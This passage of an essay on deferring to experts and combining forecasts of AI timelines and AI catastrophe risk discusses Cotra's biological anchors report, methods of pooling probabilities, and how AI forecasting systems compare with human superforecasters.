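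Garfinkel called these examples cherry-picked and said a full review would make Yudkowsky's record look better. He also admitted it might be unfair to bring up something Yudkowsky wrote at about twenty. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, he later conceded that he had not adequately supported his main claim, because he hadn't weighed the failures against Yudkowsky's long experience and early insights. He still thought the record showed a bias toward dramatic, overconfident predictions.

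One critic answered that people who break new ground inevitably have a mixed track record, and that researchers who never make bold claims simply have no embarrassing predictions to collect. The critic also pointed out that many in the field had moved toward Yudkowsky's view that AI is dangerous, and thought his judgment most useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously. Garfinkel replied that thinking originally and giving accurate probabilities are different skills.

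This distinction resolves much of the dispute. A government deciding in 2005 whether anyone should study AI risk would have done well to listen to Yudkowsky. But one that already takes the risk seriously needs to know whether its probability is nearer 5 percent or 99 percent, and his record gives little reason to prefer his estimate. It could still use his arguments but assign the risk a less extreme probability.

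### What deference costs when a field moves fast

Deferring has drawbacks even when you choose the right person. Someone who adopts a forecaster's date without the reasoning behind it can't tell which news should lead them to revise it. The forecaster may change the date after a single experiment, while people who heard it third-hand go on repeating the old one for years. Retellings also tend to leave out details, usually when the forecast was made or how unsure the author was, so two retellings of the same forecast may look like separate forecasts.

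Deference also means that fewer people check the original work. If a hundred analysts each spend a day reading a long report, some of them may find its weak assumption, but if ninety-nine rely on a summary by the hundredth, only that person can find it. Each of the ninety-nine may be acting sensibly, since one more check would take a day and probably find nothing. The problem is worse in a field where models change every few months, because by the time someone has checked a forecast, most readers have moved on to a newer one.

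Another risk arises in organizations, where employees often have to follow a manager's plan whether or not they agree with it. If the plan assumes that AGI will arrive in 2035, they may gradually come to believe that date and later give it in a survey as their own forecast.

### The biological anchors report

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" shows several of these problems, although it was careful work. Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI that could do what people do. She took a weighted average of several estimates based on biological comparisons, such as the computing power of the human brain. She then estimated when developers would have that much. GPT-3, the most advanced model at the time, had taken about 10²³ calculations to train. Cotra expected developers to close the gap by spending more money, buying cheaper chips and finding more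 efficient methods.

The result was a median date in the early 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls the report the landmark forecast of the early 2020s. The October 2022 survey showed that users of AI safety forums also relied heavily on Cotra.

Much of Cotra's report has held up well. She expected computing power to drive progress, and it did. Her forecasts of spending and chip prices were fairly close. But she assumed that better methods would make training about 30 percent more efficient each year, and according to later data the figure was about 200 percent.

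That difference can shift a forecast by several years. Suppose human-level AI needs a trillion times as much effective computing as GPT-3, and the computing power developers use for training grows 3.6-fold a year, close to the recent rate. If efficiency improves by 30 percent a year, effective computing grows by a factor of 3.6 × 1.3, or about 4.7, and developers need about 18 years. If it improves by 200 percent a year, the factor is 3.6 × 3, or 10.8, and they need just under 12 years.

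Cotra's figure came mainly from one study of six image-recognition models. In that study, the computing power needed to match a 2012 system halved about every 16 months, so efficiency improved by nearly 70 percent a year. Cotra assumed slower progress toward human-level AI because researchers can aim directly at a narrow test but not at a system that nobody has built. Her assumption was reasonable, but later work found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks, where simple improvements remain, than on easy ones like matching the 2012 system.

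She had warned readers about this part of the report. "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends," she wrote, adding that she had spent less time on it than on any other main component and expected many readers to change her assumptions. People who heard only "around 2050" would not have known to look for a mistake there.

Cotra had also moved her own forecast to 2040 by 2022, so people who still cited 2050 as her view were deferring to an opinion she no longer held. In 2023 Tom Davidson published an updated version of her model that allowed for AI speeding up AI research, and its median was 2043. Anyone who treated the two forecasts as independent would have counted much of the same model twice. In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's model with new data and found that both Cotra and Davidson had badly underestimated gains in efficiency.

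*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* goes too far in concluding that a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible, except perhaps to people who expect current methods to fail. The median LEAP expert, using a demanding definition of AGI, still gives 2050. The data have shown only that one input to Cotra's model was wrong. The AI researchers surveyed in 2019 and 2022 gave even later dates than she did, so people who deferred to her in 2020 were not foolish, but they would have done better to note her warning and check for revisions every year.

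### A procedure

The following steps let a reader learn from specialists while keeping track of which beliefs came from them. Suppose a policy adviser wants to know whether, by the end of 2027, AI will be able to complete software tasks that take a skilled person two working days.

1. Form an independent impression. The adviser spends an afternoon reading test results and settles on 40 percent.
2. Write it down with the date and the main reasons, before asking anyone. People who have heard an expert's number find it hard to remember what they thought before.
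3. Ask what the expert has seen that you haven't. The adviser's expert says 80 percent and gives three reasons: a set of published results the adviser had missed, an unreleased model that the expert has used, and the opinion of a well-known researcher.
4. Adjust for each reason separately. The adviser reads the published results and moves to 50 percent. The unreleased model is evidence that only the expert has, so the adviser relies on the expert's record of honest reports and moves to 65. The researcher's opinion adds nothing until the adviser knows what it rests on.
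5. Set a date to look again, and name the news that would bring it forward. The adviser chooses three months, or the next major release from a leading company if that comes sooner.

The sizes of these adjustments are judgments, and another careful person might end up at 55 or 75 percent. But because of the notes, the adviser will know to go back to about 50 percent if the expert later withdraws the claim about the unreleased model.

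Both numbers are worth keeping. Comments on *In defence of epistemic modesty* distinguish an "impression" from an "all-things-considered belief", which also accounts for other people's views. The adviser should use the second for decisions but give colleagues the first when they want an independent opinion. Keeping both also answers a common complaint about modesty, that nobody would produce new ideas if everyone adopted the consensus. People can explore an unpopular idea and argue for it while acting on the majority view.

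### When plain deference is better

For most questions the procedure takes more time than it is worth. If a security agency tells hospitals to install an update today, a hospital manager should install it without first assessing the flaw independently. The agency knows far more, a delay could do harm, and the agency would soon find out if its advice regularly broke things. Deference is also sensible for beginners, who need to learn a field's main terms and results before questioning them, and for anyone who needs a single figure from a source that specialists keep up to date.

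A person can also follow someone else's decision without believing it is right. A civil servant whose department plans for AGI by 2035 can write the plan and tell the minister that 2045 seems more likely. Large projects would be impossible if everyone had to agree on every assumption first.

Some readers respond to conflicting experts by trusting nobody. The Reuters Institute (2026) calls the view that no source of knowledge can be trusted "epistemic nihilism". A legislator who ignores every specialist on AI still has to vote, and will rely on whatever impression they already had, even if this feels like independence.

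## Combining several opinions into one estimate

A policy adviser who has asked several specialists about AI catastrophe may need a single number for a cost-benefit calculation. Combining the answers usually improves accuracy, but for two well-known estimates of AI risk, the choice of method can change the result sixfold.

### Which errors averaging removes

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the XPT, the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical participant's. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the median forecast would rank in about the top sixth of the group.

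Averaging forecasts helps because their errors partly cancel. Suppose three people give an event a 50, 70 and 90 percent chance, and it happens. Their Brier scores average 0.117, but their mean forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09, which is better because lower scores are more accurate. The improvement always equals the variance of the forecasts, a measure of their spread.

Now suppose three people who all expect slow progress give AI a 5, 9 and 12 percent chance of winning a gold medal in mathematics, and it wins one. Their scores average 0.835, and the average of their forecasts scores 0.834. Averaging barely helps because all three are wrong in the same direction, and adding a thousand more people who expect slow progress wouldn't help either. Experts and superforecasters in the XPT made much the same mistake about AI.

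### The usual methods

The geometric mean of odds is less familiar than the median and the arithmetic mean. Calculating it involves converting each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplying the odds together, taking the *n*th root for *n* people, and converting the result back to a probability. This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds, or log-odds. On that scale, the step from 0.1 to 1 percent is about as large as the step from 1 to 10 percent.

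In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the worried group's median probability for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent, and the skeptics' was 0.12 percent. The arithmetic mean of the two is about 10 percent. Converting them to odds (0.25 and 0.0012) and taking the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product, gives odds of 0.017, or a probability of 1.7 percent.

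| Method | When it fits | Result for 20% and 0.12% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | One estimate is right, but nobody knows which | 10.1% |
| Median | There are many estimates, and a few may be wildly wrong | 10.1% (always the same as the mean for two estimates) |
| Geometric mean of odds | All the estimates are rough attempts at the same answer, each too high or too low by some factor | 1.7% |
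| Arithmetic mean weighted by track record | Everyone has a record on similar questions | 5.1% if the skeptics get three-quarters of the weight |
| Geometric mean pushed away from 50% | Forecasters have separate evidence | 0.2% with a moderate push |

*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean and points out that averaging log-odds can give inconsistent answers. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50 percent and the other two 25 percent each. The arithmetic mean gives each event a third. Averaging log-odds gives each 32.5 percent, for a total of 97.5 percent instead of 100.

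The arithmetic mean has the opposite weakness, because it almost ignores differences between small probabilities. If the skeptics had said 0.012 percent, a tenth of their actual estimate, the arithmetic mean would still be about 10 percent, while the geometric mean would fall from 1.7 to 0.5 percent. An adviser who thinks the skeptics know something would want the result to reflect that difference. But a single answer of exactly zero can distort the geometric mean by making it zero too.

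Baron, Mellers and colleagues explain in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) that random error also pushes the arithmetic mean toward 50 percent. If the right answer is 1 percent, a careless person can easily say 10 percent, but nobody can say minus 8, so mistakes raise the mean. The median avoids this problem, and the mean of log-odds arguably does too.

The available evidence slightly favors averaging log-odds, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of odds. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) reports that this method beat both the arithmetic mean and the median on forecasts from more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. On about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, the Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.130 for the geometric mean of odds, 0.134 for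 the median and 0.138 for the arithmetic mean. These differences are small, and results on such questions are a poor guide to combining estimates from two groups that differ by a factor of more than 100.

### Why the gap between 1.7 and 10 percent matters

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) proves that for any two estimates, the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds fall on the same side of 50 percent, so either can be used to choose a side of an even bet. But governments often act on much smaller chances of disaster. If halting AI development is worthwhile only when the chance of catastrophe is above 5 percent, the arithmetic mean supports a halt and the geometric mean does not.

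The arithmetic mean seems the better choice for this decision. The two groups disagree about how the world works, so their estimates don't seem to differ only through random error. The expected number of deaths is also proportional to the probability, not to the log-odds.

But taking a simple mean of the two assumes that each group is equally likely to be right. The adviser can make that assumption explicit by asking how much weight the worried group needs before the halt is worthwhile. It needs about 25 percent with the arithmetic mean and 71 percent with the geometric mean. A minister would find it much easier to discuss whether the worried group has a one-in-four chance of being right than to discuss which formula to use.

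### When to report both views

An adviser should report the two views separately when the answers form two clusters and the decision depends on which cluster is right. Hardly anyone in the adversarial collaboration would give 10 percent or 1.7 percent as their own estimate. The median of all 22 participants would be no better, because with eleven people on each side it would fall in the gap between the groups, and adding one skeptic would lower it to the top of the skeptics' range.

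A more useful briefing would include both medians, the fact that the halt passes the test only if the worried group's figure is used, and the evidence that would bring the groups closer. The adviser should also keep estimates of different events separate. A single number is fine when the estimates scatter around one middle value and every reasonable method of combining them leads to the same decision.

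### Pushing the average away from 50 percent

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses a coin to show why an average of forecasts is sometimes too cautious. The coin's bias is unknown, and every degree of bias is equally likely. Two experts each see one flip come up heads, and each gives heads a two-thirds chance on the next flip. That is the right answer if they saw the same flip, but if they saw different flips, the coin has come up heads twice and the right answer is three-quarters. Any average of their forecasts is still two-thirds.

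Forecasters correct for this by raising the combined odds to a power above 1, which they call extremizing. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that when forecasters differ in how much they know, a small amount of extremizing is more likely to help than to harm, though it may help only slightly more than half the time. On the Metaculus questions, raising the odds to the power of 2.5 gave a score of 0.131, marginally worse than the score without extremizing.

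For AI catastrophe, it isn't even clear whether to adjust the experts' average up or down. Suppose two experts with separate evidence both say 25 percent. If they both started at 50 percent, each found evidence against the event, and their combined estimate should be 10 percent. If they both started at 10 percent, each found evidence for it, and their combined estimate should be 50 percent.

The same problem affects the 1.7 percent figure. Raising its odds to the power of 1.5 gives 0.2 percent, but this treats 50 percent as the natural starting point. Someone who starts from the risk implied by humanity's record of survival, about 1 in 3,000 per century, should move the estimate away from that figure instead, and the same power then gives 11 percent. Specialists also share much of their evidence, so the adviser has little reason to adjust the estimate at all.

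### Weighting by track record

An adviser can take a simple average without knowing the forecasters' records. Weighted averaging, however, requires data on past performance, as Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) note in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*.

Where such data exist, they can matter more than the choice of formula. Metaculus runs tournaments between AI systems ("bots") and its best human forecasters ("Pros"). In spring 2026, the top bot scored 4.5 points per question below the Pro team. Teams of two to ten top bots trailed by only about 2 points, but larger teams did worse as weaker bots joined. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the summer tournament, a team of the ten best bots trailed by 0.26 points and a team of all 274 trailed by 12.08. On a yes-or-no question, a 12-point gap means the Pros gave the actual outcome a probability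 about 13 percent higher, for example 68 percent instead of 60.

Metaculus chose the top bots by their scores on many similar questions. Nobody has a comparable record on AI catastrophes, so the adviser can use track records to weight forecasts of next year's AI progress but not forecasts of extinction.

### Allowing for copying

Suppose an adviser puts a risk at 2 percent and ten equally well-informed colleagues all say 10 percent. If all eleven errors are independent, each log-odds value should get equal weight. The log-odds are −3.89 for 2 percent and −2.20 for 10 percent, and the average across all eleven people is −2.35, or 8.7 percent.

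If the colleagues' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the formula for the effective number of opinions counts them as 1.8 people instead of 10:

(−3.89 + 1.8 × −2.20) / 2.8 = −2.80

This converts to 5.7 percent. Even if all ten had copied one person, the adviser should move to about 4.5 percent, because that person's view counts as much as the adviser's own.

The 5.7 percent figure depends on the adviser having reached 2 percent independently. If the adviser read the same reports as everyone else and is just as likely to share their mistakes, all eleven opinions should get equal weight and the estimate returns to 8.7 percent. That estimate deserves less confidence than it would if all eleven people had worked separately.

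### AI forecasters as another opinion

An adviser can now also ask an AI forecasting system, which searches for relevant information, consults one or more language models and gives a probability with reasons. Earlier in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters were still ahead of AI by 0.017 Brier points on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting skill, and projected that AI would catch up in November.

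In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no statistically significant difference between several AI systems and superforecasters, which is weaker than showing that they are equal. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms.

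Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from July 2024 and came from people working largely alone, with little chance to update, although superforecasters do better in teams. It also said that many questions were unlike those that real decision-makers ask, and that AI systems might be copying market prices. One model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen.

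*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the copying objection using ForecastBench's market questions, on which 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the price shown to forecasters. After a correction for the number of tests, no entry demonstrably beat the price, including that of the superforecasters, who had also seen it. A forecast close to the price does not prove copying, since a good independent forecaster might agree with the market. But an adviser who already has a market price should not count a similar AI forecast as a full extra opinion.

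The Metaculus tournaments avoid several of these problems. The Pros' forecasts are current, the Pros can discuss each question and see one another's forecasts, and the bots can't see what the Pros predict. The bot team trailed the Pros by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. By summer 2026 the gap was 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance, though four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, which has hundreds of entrants, for the first time. In late 2026, the best AI systems are therefore about as good as top human forecasters on short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall, but Good Judgment warned that if the old format were repeated, the new human forecasts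 would go out of date too.

Asking several AI models for a forecast may add little to asking one. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven leading models gave nearly identical forecasts for 104 football matches, so their errors were nearly identical too. Football may exaggerate the problem, because good forecasters of any kind tend to agree about well-studied teams. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) sets a sensible example for advisers by showing forecasts from three AI companies' systems, with the systems' reasons, beside those of experts and the Metaculus community.

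### What AI forecasters have yet to prove

Policy usually depends on conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a catastrophe if a government passes a certain law. In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten reported that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute thought the systems had since improved but were still behind top superforecasters.

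Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what effect a law would have. Governments may be most likely to pass strict AI laws after a frightening accident, so catastrophe could be more likely when such a law passes, even if the law reduces the danger. The institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same point with one thing changed.

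AI forecasters have also underestimated AI. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution in September. The institute's experts say that telling a system to assume rapid progress does not fix this, because the system just raises every AI-related estimate without working out what rapid progress would imply.

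Nobody knows how well AI systems forecast events decades away. A system asked about the risk of catastrophe by 2100 may also find surveys of specialists online and base its answer on them. The adviser should read the system's reasons and give its estimate no extra weight if they are based on those surveys.
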